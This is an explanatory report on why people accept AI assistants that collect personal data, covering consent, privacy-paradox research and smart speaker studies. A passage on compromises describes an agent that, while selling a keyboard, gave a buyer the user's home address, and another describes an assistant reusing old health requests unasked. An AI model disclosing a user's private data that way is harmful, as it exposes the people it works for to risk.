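# Why people accept AI assistants that collect personal data, and what follows when that data is concentrated

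## AI assistants, the data they need and the consent they ask for

An AI assistant is software that answers questions or carries out tasks in response to spoken or written requests in ordinary language. Examples include Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Every assistant collects some data about its users. The newest ones need far more than earlier ones did, because they send emails, fill in forms and pay for things as well as answering questions.

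Booking a medical appointment shows how much personal data an AI assistant can need. Suppose a woman with a bad knee asks her assistant to find a specialist and arrange a visit for next week. Hers is an *agentic assistant*, meaning one that carries out tasks across her apps and accounts, often without a prompt for each step. It has to read her calendar to find a free slot, and search her email for her family doctor's referral and, later, the clinic's confirmation. It needs her location to rule out clinics on the far side of the city, and her insurance details to rule out those that do not accept her plan. If the clinic wants a deposit, the assistant needs a way to pay, and if the clinic takes bookings only through a patient website, it also needs her login. *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the Washington think tank New America, describes a similar booking, in which the agent takes the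 user's preference for mornings from a calendar, her usual transport from a navigation app and her insurance from a health app, without having to ask her for any of it.

Most of these sources hold much more than the one fact the booking requires. An inbox with a referral in it also has years of other mail. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Grantham-Philips (2026) quotes Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information at the University of Toronto, as saying that an agent with access to a credit card can take in its whole transaction history almost at once. Companies have built ways to limit what agents can see and do. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes how a payment service can give the company's agent a single-use card number, which keeps the real one hidden. ChatGPT's Wallet feature completes a purchase only with the user's approval, as Ortiz reported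 in *Dots opens up* (2026).

The assistant may also keep details after the visit, such as her preference for mornings, her insurer and her knee trouble. Keeping them can be convenient, but they can also turn up where she did not expect them. In another of New America's examples, a user asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. When the same user later applies for disability accommodations, the assistant draws on the old request, unasked, to recommend insurance coverage.

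### Three kinds of assistant

Assistants differ a good deal in what they collect, and people took them up at different times.

The *voice assistant* came first. It answers spoken commands, and it mainly collects recordings of the user's voice and a log of what the user wanted. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011. Amazon followed in 2014 with the Echo, the first widely sold *smart speaker*, a home device built around a voice assistant, and Google Assistant arrived in 2016. By 2018, some 18% of US adults, or 43 million people, owned a smart speaker, according to an NPR and Edison Research survey summarised in PhoneArena's *New report shows that only 18% of adults in the U.S. own*. The share had roughly doubled to 35% by February 2026, according to a survey in Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026). The market research firm Parks Associates reports a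 higher figure, half of US internet households, in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), but it counts households rather than adults, leaves out homes without internet and includes speakers with screens. Worldwide, Amazon has sold more than 600 million Alexa devices, as Gülen reported in *Amazon* (2026), but some homes have several and some devices are surely no longer used. None of these figures covers phones, where many people use Siri or Google Assistant without owning a smart speaker.

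The *chatbot* collects conversations. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made this kind of assistant popular, and people tell it things they would not have told a smart speaker. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a user who types that they woke up anxious about a cardiology appointment, which discloses health information without opening a medical record. A chatbot with memory can carry such details from one conversation into the next. At first, ChatGPT stored details mainly when it received a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. Since April 2025, it has automatically compiled memories from past chats in the background.

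Chatbots now have by far the largest published numbers of active users of any kind of AI assistant. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes an interview with the head of its consumer business. It had 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg's reporting. In the United States, 49% of adults use a chatbot, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Pew data reported in Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) adds that 24% of adults use one daily and 51% do not use them at all, so general claims that people have accepted AI need qualifying.

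An *agentic assistant* connects to a user's accounts and keeps working while the user is away. It uses the same sort of language model as a chatbot, but as Grantham-Philips explains, the model runs in a loop, so it can take one step, check the result and take another without waiting for a prompt. Companies introduced these assistants gradually. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) quotes an executive as saying the feature was meant to help users "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask". In July 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which it describes as an agent for longer tasks across connected apps and files. Products for the general public followed in September 2026, when Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched its agents, which it calls dots.

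OpenAI's examples show why an agentic assistant needs so much data. According to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot will catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, without being asked at the time. To notice a change in a bill, the software needs access to earlier bills and has to keep checking new ones. A voice assistant collects data when someone speaks to it (or when it mistakes another sound for its name), and a chatbot does so when someone types. An agentic assistant may collect data all day. Dots can also use more than 10,000 plug-ins, including Gmail, Google Drive and the grocery service Instacart, as Сизов reported in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus* (2026).

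Far fewer people use Muse or dots than use ChatGPT. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October 2026. Some of them may not use Muse regularly, and even if all of them did, they would number less than a hundredth of ChatGPT's weekly users. It is unclear how many people use dots. Until December, dots came only with a plan that costs $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to its $20 plan and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. According to DoNews, ChatGPT has over 100 million paying users, which is a rough upper limit on the number of people who use dots.

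The three kinds of assistant are already starting to overlap. ClawBeat reports that 250 million people speak to ChatGPT each week, by dictation or in conversation. Amazon has also rebuilt its voice assistant on generative AI as Alexa+, and has included it in US Prime subscriptions at no extra cost since February 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Gülen reports that 97% of the devices Amazon has ever shipped can run it. Someone who bought a speaker years ago to set kitchen timers can therefore get a different kind of assistant without buying anything new.

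### What the terms mean

Several terms recur in arguments about these products, and some have a narrower meaning there than in everyday speech. The example of the woman with the bad knee can illustrate most of them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines *personal data* as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Her name and policy number qualify. So does a note that the tenant of a certain flat is free on Tuesday morning, if someone could work out from the address who the tenant is. *Special-category data* is personal data that EU law protects more strictly, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation. The referral letter falls into this category, and a calendar entry that reads "knee surgeon, 9.30" reveals much the same thing, though few people think of their calendar as containing health data.

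A *connector* is a link that lets an assistant read from or act in another service, such as email, a calendar or a bank account. Reading and acting can be separate permissions, so the patient might let the assistant search her inbox for the referral but not send mail in her name. Many connectors use a shared technical standard, the Model Context Protocol, which New America compares to a USB-C plug because it works with a wide range of services. *Memory* is information about a user that an assistant keeps and reuses after a conversation ends, such as the patient's preference for mornings.

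*Aggregation* means joining separate pieces of data about a person, which can reveal what no single piece does. A gap in a woman's calendar every Tuesday, a regular bus journey across town and a monthly payment to a pharmacy could each have many explanations. Someone who sees all three may guess that she is having a course of treatment, and roughly what for. *Data concentration* means that a few companies hold many kinds of data about many people. As long as her bank, her clinic and her email provider each hold only their own part, no company has the full picture of her. If she and millions of others connect all of those accounts to the same assistant, the company behind it might have the full picture of each of them.

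A *compromise* is a loss of control over data or an account through attack, error or unauthorised access. For example, a thief can get into the patient's assistant and through it into her email. A compromise can also happen without a thief. Grantham-Philips describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let an agent sell a keyboard for him online. The agent gave the buyer Robb's home address, and the buyer turned up outside late at night before Robb knew there was a deal.

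A *bystander* is someone whose data an assistant handles even though they never agreed to use the assistant. If the patient's sister once emailed her about having a knee operation, a search of the inbox for anything about knees will bring up that email too. Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's inbox or texts is also reading what friends and family sent.

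### How consent is supposed to work

*Consent-based regulation* permits a use of data because the person knew of it and agreed, or did not opt out. The company first gives notice of what it will collect and why, usually in a privacy policy or on a set-up screen. People can then choose whether to use the product and, often, which settings to use. Some uses require the user to act, such as by connecting a mailbox, while others are allowed unless the user opts out. Meta may by default use what people ask Muse, though they can switch this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. A company that relies on consent under EU law needs active agreement, which must meet further conditions to be valid, while much American practice accepts silence. Products can also ask for permission during use. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let ChatGPT users decide when connected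 apps must ask, for instance every time or only before they make changes. People also have the right to withdraw consent, disconnect the account and stop further collection, but this does not by itself erase data already collected. Grantham-Philips notes that a user can turn off the sharing of memory between dots and ChatGPT, but that information the agent has already received does not automatically disappear.

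All of this depends heavily on one person's decision, often made on a phone in the middle of setting something up. One question is why people accept assistants that collect so much about them. Chatbot use has climbed quickly in a country where 40% of adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and only 16% expect a positive one, according to Pew figures reported by Tech Newsday. People can be pessimistic about AI in general without worrying about their own data, so these figures do not show that anyone is acting against their beliefs, but they make it hard to explain acceptance by enthusiasm alone. Another question is which of the resulting risks people's consent can control. The woman with the bad knee can refuse to connect her bank account, but it is much less obvious whether she has any say over what a company infers from her calendar, what a thief could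 take, or what happens to her sister's email.

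## Do people who worry about privacy act on it?

One possible reason people accept AI assistants is that they care less about privacy than they say. Researchers call the apparent gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their behaviour the *privacy paradox*. Daniel Solove's *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) traces the name to a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne, although Susan Barnes had used it in 2006.

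Researchers observed this gap between concern and behavior before it was called the privacy paradox. In 2000 Sarah Spiekermann, Jens Grossklags and Bettina Berendt had volunteers shop online with the help of an animated chatbot, which asked them many personal questions irrelevant to the purchase. The volunteers had to sign a form agreeing to the sale of their data to an anonymous buyer. As Solove recounts, most of them, including many who had said they cared about privacy, still disclosed enough in a single session for someone to build a fairly revealing profile.

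People use the phrase "privacy paradox" for at least three different claims. The first is that concern does not predict behaviour, so worried people disclose as much as everyone else. The second is that concern predicts behaviour only weakly. The third is that people sell their data for less than they say it is worth. Surveys can compare worried people with unworried ones, but finding out what people will accept for their data requires an experiment with something real at stake.

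### How well concern predicts behaviour

Several meta-analyses have pooled hundreds of surveys on how much people worry about privacy and what they do online. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. People who worried more were less likely to use online services, shared less information and took more measures to protect themselves, but worry did not predict whether people used social networks. These findings held across genders, cultures and national legal systems. They contradict the claim that concern makes no difference to what people do, except for the use of social networks, which supplied some of the best-known examples of this "privacy paradox".

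The links between concern and behavior are weak, though. *Does the privacy paradox exist?* (Dienlin and Sun, 2021) reports a correlation of −0.13 between privacy concern and sharing information, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to −0.07. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and the minus sign means that people who worry more tend to share less. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in concern account for about 1.7% of the variation in how much people share.

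A correlation of −0.13 is too weak to predict what a particular person will do, but it would make a noticeable difference among millions of users. Suppose half of a group worry about privacy and half of the whole group share data freely. About 43.5% of the worried people would then share freely, compared with 56.5% of the others.

A 2020 meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that the privacy paradox exists. They fitted a statistical model in which concern and perceived risk affect what people intend to disclose, and those intentions affect what they actually disclose. They found no significant direct effect of concern on disclosure and took this as confirmation of the paradox.

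Dienlin and Sun argue that this leaves out the main way concern should affect behaviour. If worry makes people intend to share less, and they then share less, worry has changed their behaviour. The simple correlation between concern and disclosure in Yu's data was −0.063, which is statistically distinguishable from zero but tiny, accounting for about 0.4% of the variation in disclosure. Dienlin and Sun also found errors in the model comparison behind Yu's conclusion. Yu's team had reported a very poor fit for a model that, by construction, fits the data perfectly.

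Dienlin and Sun then asked whether the correlations were large enough to matter, treating anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as too small. Baruh's whole confidence interval lies outside that range. Yu's runs from −0.12 to about −0.01, so the test is inconclusive for Yu's data. They also calculated that Yu's result is about four times as probable if the true correlation is around −0.10 as it is if the true correlation is zero, which favours an effect. This reanalysis deserves some caution because Yu's team did not publish the results of the individual studies, so Dienlin and Sun could not check them, and because Dienlin discloses that most of his own earlier studies went against the paradox. Their point about intentions is a logical one, however, and does not depend on the quality of Yu's data.

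Even a well-established correlation would not show what causes what. *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, a meta-analysis of 305 empirical papers in the journal *Information Systems Research*, identifies 24 proposed causes of concern, 7 proposed consequences and 6 factors that researchers have proposed as both. Trust could plausibly be both, since people who trust a company may worry less about it, and people who worry less may find it easier to trust. Most of the studies behind Yu's figures questioned people only once and relied on their own accounts of what they did, which makes it very hard to tell cause from consequence.

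These correlations only compare people with one another, so neither a strong nor a weak one shows whether people protect their privacy as much as they want to. If everyone in a survey began to share twice as much, the most worried people would still share the least, and the correlation would stay exactly the same.

### General worries and specific acts

The correlations may be weak partly because researchers often ask about privacy in general and then try to predict something much narrower. In the 1970s the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts behaviour best when both are equally specific, an idea known as the *compatibility principle*. For example, someone's general view of the environment is a poor guide to whether they will cycle to work next Tuesday, because the distance and the weather matter too. Asking what they think of cycling to work that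 day would give a much better prediction.

The same applies to the woman with the bad knee who is deciding whether to connect her email to an assistant. A survey question on how concerned she is about online privacy leaves out nearly everything about that decision, including which company would get the data, how long the company would keep it and how badly she wants the appointment. A more informative question would be whether she minds that company's software searching her inbox for a referral.

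Yu's figures allow a rough test of the compatibility principle, which holds that specific attitudes predict specific acts better than general attitudes do. Researchers usually treat privacy concern as a general, lasting disposition and perceived risk as a judgement about a more specific situation. As the principle predicts, perceived risk had the stronger correlation with disclosure, at −0.165 compared with −0.063 for concern. These correlations are still weak, accounting for only 2.7% and 0.4% of the variation in disclosure, and Yu's team did not explain how the underlying studies measured concern or risk. A closer match between attitude and act might predict disclosure better. Dienlin and Sabine Trepte argued in 2015 that the privacy paradox disappears when researchers measure both at the same level of detail.

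The principle may also help explain the result for social networks. People join them for many reasons, such as having friends there already, and a worried person can join and then be careful. danah boyd and Eszter Hargittai found that most of the young adult Facebook users they studied managed their privacy settings at least to some extent, as Solove notes. People can be careful with AI assistants too, for instance by connecting a calendar but not a bank account. Figures for how many people use an assistant count careful and careless users alike, so they are weak evidence of how many are worried.

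### What people will take for their data

Experiments with prices seem to support the paradox more strongly. Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch let people in Germany buy a DVD from one of two online stores. One store was a euro cheaper but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income. The other asked for year of birth and favourite colour. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper store, although 95% had said they were interested in protecting their personal information. Cofone (2026) points out in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that when the prices were the same, people showed no preference for the store that asked for less sensitive data. So the lower price cannot fully explain why buyers gave up the more sensitive data.

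A study of Gmail users by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler is closer to the choices that AI assistants present. Respondents rated automated email scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness on average. Yet only about 35% were willing to pay for an email service without it, and the median amount those people would pay was $15 a year.

These results suggest that people don't value privacy highly, but willingness to pay is only one way to measure that value. Economists distinguish *willingness to pay*, the most someone would give to get something they lack, from *willingness to accept*, the least they would take to give up something they have. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) tested whether the two differ for personal data.

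Researchers recruited 349 women shopping at a mall near Pittsburgh and gave them gift cards for completing a short survey. One card was worth $10 and was anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link the woman's name to what she bought with it. Some women received one of the cards and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two. Switching took almost no effort because both bins of cards were within reach.

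| How the researchers offered the cards | Women who took the anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Gave her the anonymous $10 card, then offered a swap | 37 of 71 (52.1%) |
| Let her choose, describing the anonymous card first | 35 of 83 (42.2%) |
| Let her choose, describing the $12 card first | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Gave her the $12 card, then offered a swap | 6 of 62 (9.7%) |

All of these women faced the same choice between $2 and anonymity, so if each had a settled price for her privacy, about the same proportion of each group should have chosen anonymity. But those who started with anonymity were five times as likely to end up with it as those who started without it. The order in which the researchers described the cards also seemed to matter, though that result was only marginally significant. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because 95.7% of a fifth group took the anonymous card when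 it was also the more valuable one.

Acquisti and colleagues turned these proportions into rough prices by assuming that privacy was worth $2 to every woman who took the anonymous card and nothing to the rest. This gives an average of $1.04 among women who started with the anonymous card and $0.19 among those who started with the other card. The first figure is about 5.5 times the second, compared with an average ratio of 2.92 in earlier studies of ordinary private goods. The assumption is crude, and we cannot work out the value of access to someone's email from a $2 difference at one mall. But the experiment shows that a low price may partly reflect how the seller framed the offer.

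A later, larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2024), Lin and Strulov-Shlain asked more than 5,000 Facebook users and online panelists what they would want in return for access to their data. People valued their data 22% less when sharing was the default than when they had to opt in. Suggesting a price between $0 and $50, rather than between $50 and $100, lowered valuations by 37%.

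In the best-known experiment on giving up data for a small reward, researchers asked MIT undergraduates for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students a pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the proportion who protected their friends' privacy. The experiment was part of a project that distributed Bitcoin to the university's 4,494 undergraduates. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker released the first version of the study in 2017, and the published version is Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*.

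The addresses that students gave up for pizza belonged to their friends, who had no say in the exchange. A student who handed them over may have been careless with other people's data and still quite protective of her own. The result therefore doesn't prove that people will sell their own privacy for a slice of pizza, although it is often treated as proof of this.

The same project, by Athey and colleagues, also tested choices about the students' own data. When students picked a digital wallet for their Bitcoin, the featured options appeared in random order. The small differences in how easy each option was to reach affected which one they adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Extra information about the privacy trade-offs did not make students more likely to follow those preferences.

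Other experiments have found that information can help. In research that Acquisti and colleagues review, shoppers paid somewhat more to buy from sites with better privacy protection, but only when the researchers made that protection easy to see. This may be compatible with the digital wallet finding, since a simple label beside a price is easier to use than an explanation of how digital wallets work.

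### What acceptance reveals

Some economists and lawyers think all this makes the paradox easy to resolve. They hold that people's choices are a better guide to what they want than their answers to surveys, a principle known as *revealed preference*. On this view, someone who says she values privacy and then connects her inbox to an assistant values the assistant more.

Surveys may overstate how much people value privacy. Respondents usually don't have to give anything up for it, and most people will say they want more of a good thing on those terms. The law professor James Cooper, whom Solove quotes, says the real question for policymakers is "How willing are consumers to swap personal data for other things they value?" The economist Caleb Fuller likewise argues that people express more demand for privacy when they don't have to consider what they would give up for it. If most people really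 are content to trade their data for products, rules that prevent it might make those products worse or more expensive for the sake of a minority. Omri Ben-Shahar, another law professor, adds that people who do object can change their settings or buy anonymising services for less than $100 a year.

This reading is closely related to the *privacy calculus*, the theory that people disclose data when the benefit they expect exceeds the risk they expect. But a choice reveals someone's preferences only about the options as she understands them. *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (Svirsky, 2018) describes ignorance as the other common explanation for the mismatch between words and actions, and argues from an online experiment that neither explanation is enough. Researchers have proposed many more, including resignation and a bias towards immediate rewards. *The privacy paradox* (Barth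 and de Jong, 2017) counted 35 theories in 32 papers.

Solove makes a more basic objection, which would apply even if people understood their options perfectly. He argues that there is no paradox, because people who say they value privacy are expressing a general view, while their decision to hand over data concerns a particular risk, involving particular data and a particular company. A woman who lets an assistant search her inbox for a referral has judged that this is worth the risk, but she may still value privacy highly, just as someone who drives to work in the rain may still value her life highly.

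Solove adds that sharing data does not mean giving up all privacy in it. The woman with the bad knee can show the referral to her assistant and still expect the company not to sell it, leak it or use it against her. People may also care about privacy for reasons that have little to do with their own data. Someone with little to hide might still want journalists and political opponents to have privacy. Solove argues that privacy matters partly because of what it does for society, and that adding up the prices individuals put on their own privacy can't measure that value.

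Solove's argument is a convincing objection to measuring the value of privacy by whether people trade their data for a small reward. But if each choice is evidence only about its own context, it is hard to imagine any behaviour that could show that people care little about privacy. Lawmakers still need to know how much convenience people would give up for more protection, and people's choices are some of the only evidence they have. A pattern that persisted across many companies, kinds of data and default settings would be harder to dismiss than a single trade at a mall.

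In existing experiments, people's privacy choices shift when the defaults do. *What Is Privacy Worth?* concludes that revealed-preference arguments lose their force when choices are so easy to change. The field experiment in *Designing Consent* found a similar effect with cookie banners. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time when the banner did not steer them, but when an option was put behind extra clicks, many chose whatever was easier to reach. Users were often willing to share data, then, but the banner's design also strongly influenced their choices.

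Cofone argues that people accept data collection because they cannot tell what the risks are. He offered 357 people a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if he could publish their name and favourite drink on a website. They could also wait a week, learn more about the website and then decide. When both waiting and deciding at once were free, 21.8% waited. When waiting cost a dollar, 14.4% still waited. When deciding at once cost a dollar, 60.8% waited and 10% paid to lock in the private voucher. Cofone infers that people wanted to keep their options open more than they wanted to guard against temptation.

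The experiment gives only modest support for that. The difference between 14.4% and 10% is a handful of people, and many of those who waited may have just wanted the extra dollar, since all the vouchers arrived on the same day. Another 29% gave up a dollar to choose publication immediately, which is hard to explain if they wanted more information. Still, his broader point seems right. People who don't know what a company will do with their data cannot weigh the risk accurately, so their acceptance is weak evidence of how they would choose if they did know.

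Someone who connects her inbox to an assistant shows that she preferred using it on those terms to not using it, given what she knew and how the company presented the choice. Her concern about privacy therefore doesn't override everything else. But her choice doesn't show how much money she would want for the same access if privacy were the default, or whether she would agree to other uses of what the assistant finds.

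### Evidence on newer technologies

Much of this research concerns shopping sites and Facebook, and it may not apply to AI assistants. *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox* (Herriger, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 179 studies to find evidence on newer technologies. Many were about connected devices or AI, including 21 on smart assistants, but a good number were about social networks and websites.

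They examined how far these studies considered context, using a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. She argues that whether a flow of information respects privacy depends on whom the information is about, who or what sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it is sent. For example, a patient may be happy for her doctor to send a scan to a surgeon in confidence, but not to her employer.

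In 79.3% of the studies, the researchers did not specify the conditions under which the data would be shared, such as how long the recipient would keep it. In 68.7%, they did not examine whether people's sensitivity varied with who received the data. Herriger and colleagues conclude that the gap between concern and behaviour is "not inherently paradoxical" and reflects a failure to account for context. This is plausible and fits both the compatibility principle and Solove's argument. But the fact that most studies left out parts of the context does not show that the gap would close if they included them.

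Herriger and colleagues did their review in 2022, so it covers almost nothing since ChatGPT made chatbots popular, and it predates the agentic assistants that companies now sell to the public. Only four of the 179 studies looked at whether people react differently to continuous monitoring than to one-time collection. That difference matters a great deal for an assistant that keeps checking someone's email after she has stopped thinking about it.

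## What studies of smart speakers found about who adopts and why

Smart speakers are a good test of why people accept assistants, because they put a microphone in the home that listens all the time for a *wake word*, such as "Alexa". Once the device hears it, it starts sending speech to the company's servers. People have had more than ten years to decide whether they want one, and researchers have studied both those who bought one and those who refused.

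### Why people bought a speaker, or didn't

Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, interviewed 17 smart speaker users and 17 non-users around a university in Michigan. The users also kept a diary for a week. The adverts for the study did not mention privacy, so they probably did not attract people who were unusually worried about it. The non-users were not typical, because all of them had considered getting a speaker and the researchers left out anyone who had decided against it mainly because of the price.

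Nine of the non-users thought a speaker would not be useful enough. The other eight objected over privacy. Some of them expected the company to change its terms whenever it liked, while others trusted the company but thought hackers might listen in. The users had mostly wanted convenience, and 11 of them enjoyed being among the first to own new gadgets. None of the users mentioned privacy when they explained where they had put the speaker.

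Most users had reasons for not worrying. Some said their lives were too dull to interest anyone, and some said recording everything would take too much storage. Others thought Amazon or Google would protect their data out of self-interest. Eleven users accepted that they were trading privacy for convenience. Five said they tried not to think about it, and one had never connected the speaker with privacy until the interview.

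Interviews with 34 people can't show how common these attitudes are. Liao, Vitak and colleagues surveyed 1,160 staff at two American universities in January 2018 for *Understanding the Role of Privacy and Trust in Intelligent Personal Assistant Adoption*. Of the 425 who explained why they did not use the assistant on their phone, only 7% gave privacy or trust as the main reason. Most saw no use for it or found it a nuisance.

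Privacy mattered more in the comparison between people who owned a smart speaker and people who didn't. Each extra point of worry about the assistant's data, on a five-point scale, went with 39% lower odds of owning a speaker. That would lower a 29% chance of owning one to about 20%. General concern about privacy did not predict ownership, and owners worried more than non-owners about data collection by phone apps. This fits the compatibility principle, since worry about the assistant's data predicted ownership better than general privacy concern did.

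Trust in the companies also mattered. Among the 816 people without a speaker, 52.1% were sure they would not buy one, 41.4% might or might not, and 6.5% expected to buy one within a year. People open to buying were more concerned about privacy in general than those who had ruled it out, but also more confident that companies would keep the assistant's data safe. Liao and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so people who already wanted a speaker may have come to trust the company because they wanted one. Their sample was also unusually educated, with 92% holding a degree.

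*Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* describes focus groups that the same team later held with 65 of the respondents. Users and non-users had similar levels of general privacy concern, but non-users worried more about voice assistants, scoring 3.32 out of 5 compared with 2.75 for users.

Consumer surveys have found smaller gaps or none. WARC, a marketing research company, reports a Voicebot survey in which 27.7% of non-owners and 21.9% of owners were "very concerned" about smart speakers and privacy. YouGov relayed figures showing that 57% of non-owners and 58% of owners feared that hackers could use a speaker to reach their personal information. Privacy worries keep some people from buying a speaker, but many worried people buy one anyway.

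### After the purchase

*Only If It Affects Me!* (Haug, Lanza and Gewald, 2021) found that privacy worries were a barrier before people adopted a smart speaker but mattered less once they were using it. The study followed 24 people in Germany for six months and exposed them to three interventions designed to make them worry about privacy. Users said they would give up the speaker only if something happened to them directly, and they dismissed information about data leaks from other companies. The sample is small, and people may be wrong about what would make them stop.

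In *Privacy and smart speakers*, Lutz and Newlands (2021) studied what owners do to protect their privacy. They surveyed 367 people in the UK in late 2019, nearly all of them current users, and analysed the 336 who had an Amazon or Google speaker. Respondents were moderately worried about outside developers and about contractors listening to recordings, a practice newspapers had reported on that spring. They were much less worried about the people they lived with.

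Few of them acted on their worries. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"), they averaged 1.76 for technical steps such as muting or unplugging the speaker, 1.64 for steps such as deleting recordings, and 1.44 for steps such as avoiding sensitive topics near it. Almost three-quarters never turned the speaker off for a serious or private conversation. Worry about Amazon or Google was associated with more muting and deleting, but worry about contractors, one of the two most common worries, made no significant difference.

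Lutz and Newlands suggest that some users may suffer from *privacy cynicism*, the belief that protecting oneself is pointless. As possible evidence, they note that people reviewed and deleted their data less if they worried more about the government. This evidence is weak because the survey did not measure cynicism, and the statistical model included seven overlapping worries, which can produce odd results for any one of them. When the researchers combined the four worries about companies and governments into a single measure, it did not predict any kind of protective behaviour.

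The Michigan interviews are better evidence of cynicism, at least for a few people. Two of the users had once taken great care to avoid services that collected their data. One of them said that looking for alternatives took so much time that "it was just too much to fight, and I just gave up."

### Selection or adaptation?

Two processes could explain why owners seem calmer than non-owners. In *selection*, the most worried people never buy, so owners were calmer from the start. In *adaptation*, owners were once as worried as anyone else but stopped worrying as they got used to the device.

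Suppose 50 out of 100 people buy a speaker. The table shows how many in each group might be worried.

| | Buyers, before the purchase | Buyers, a year later | Non-buyers, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Adaptation only | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

A survey at the end of the year would find 10 worried owners and 30 worried non-owners in both cases, so a single survey like Liao's can't distinguish selection from adaptation, however many people answer it.

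To tell selection from adaptation, researchers would have to measure people's worries before anyone buys a speaker and ask the same people again months later. A gap between future buyers and everyone else at the start would be evidence of selection. If buyers' worries then fell more than everyone else's, that would be evidence of adaptation. Giving speakers to a random half of a group of non-owners would be better still, because the recipients would not have selected themselves.

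Of these studies, the German one comes closest to the right design because it followed the same people over time. It suggests some adaptation. The eight people in Michigan who refused a speaker on privacy grounds are fairly direct evidence of selection. Both probably happen, but 24 people are too few to show how much each contributes.

Gifts could help to separate selection from adaptation. Nearly half of the speaker owners in Liao's survey had received theirs as a present, so they had done less selecting than buyers. If they were just as relaxed as the buyers, adaptation would look more likely. Liao and colleagues did not report this comparison, and it would be imperfect because a worried person can leave a present unused.

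Even a good before-and-after study could miss part of the adaptation. The two users who had stopped resisting data collection did so before they bought a speaker, after years of using other products had worn them down. In a study that began just before the purchase, they would look like people who had never minded.

### What owners knew

Owners may also seem calm because they don't know what the company keeps. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Their software randomly selected up to five of each person's stored recordings and played them during the survey, so that people judged real examples.

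At the time, both companies kept recordings indefinitely unless the user deleted them. Only 48.3% of the owners knew this, while 41.4% thought the company kept them temporarily and 4.3% thought it did not keep them at all. Of the 116 owners, 51 knew they could look through their recordings. Of those 51, 28 knew they could delete recordings, and nine had deleted any.

Most of the owners did not find their recordings especially sensitive, and many called them mundane. But 44.8% wanted to delete at least one recording they heard, and 77.8% said they would probably turn on automatic deletion if the company offered it. Almost a quarter said they planned to protect their privacy because of something they had learned from the survey, though some probably soon forgot. Ignorance explains these owners' lack of worry better than adaptation does, because people can't have got used to a practice they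 had never heard of.

Malkin and colleagues recruited smart speaker owners through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the participants may have been younger and better with technology than most owners. They also had to install a browser extension to take part, which probably put off the most cautious owners.

People often knew about the privacy controls but didn't use them. In the Michigan study, 15 of the 17 users knew about the log of their recordings, but only one had deleted anything from it. Most of those who opened it did so for amusement. Eleven knew that the speaker had a mute button, but only two had used it, one of them mainly to stop a child playing with the device. Both doubted that the button really stopped the microphone. Others pointed out that walking over to press a button defeats the purpose of a device that works by voice. Several wanted something like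 a browser's private mode, which would stop the company from saving a request. Lau and colleagues conclude that the existing controls did not match what people needed. If so, low use of the controls is poor evidence that people didn't care about privacy.

### Other people in the home

The person who sets up a speaker usually controls its settings and can review its recordings, including those of other people. About a third of the recordings in Malkin's survey were of someone else in the household, and another 4.3% were of guests. More than half of the owners who had reviewed their recordings had found recordings of other people, but only four had discussed one with the person in it.

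One user in Michigan checked what house sitters had asked the speaker while he was away, which he admitted was "a little voyeuristic". Another liked to replay his children's questions, much as other parents look at baby pictures. A woman whose husband had set up their speaker didn't know about the mute button or the log of past requests.

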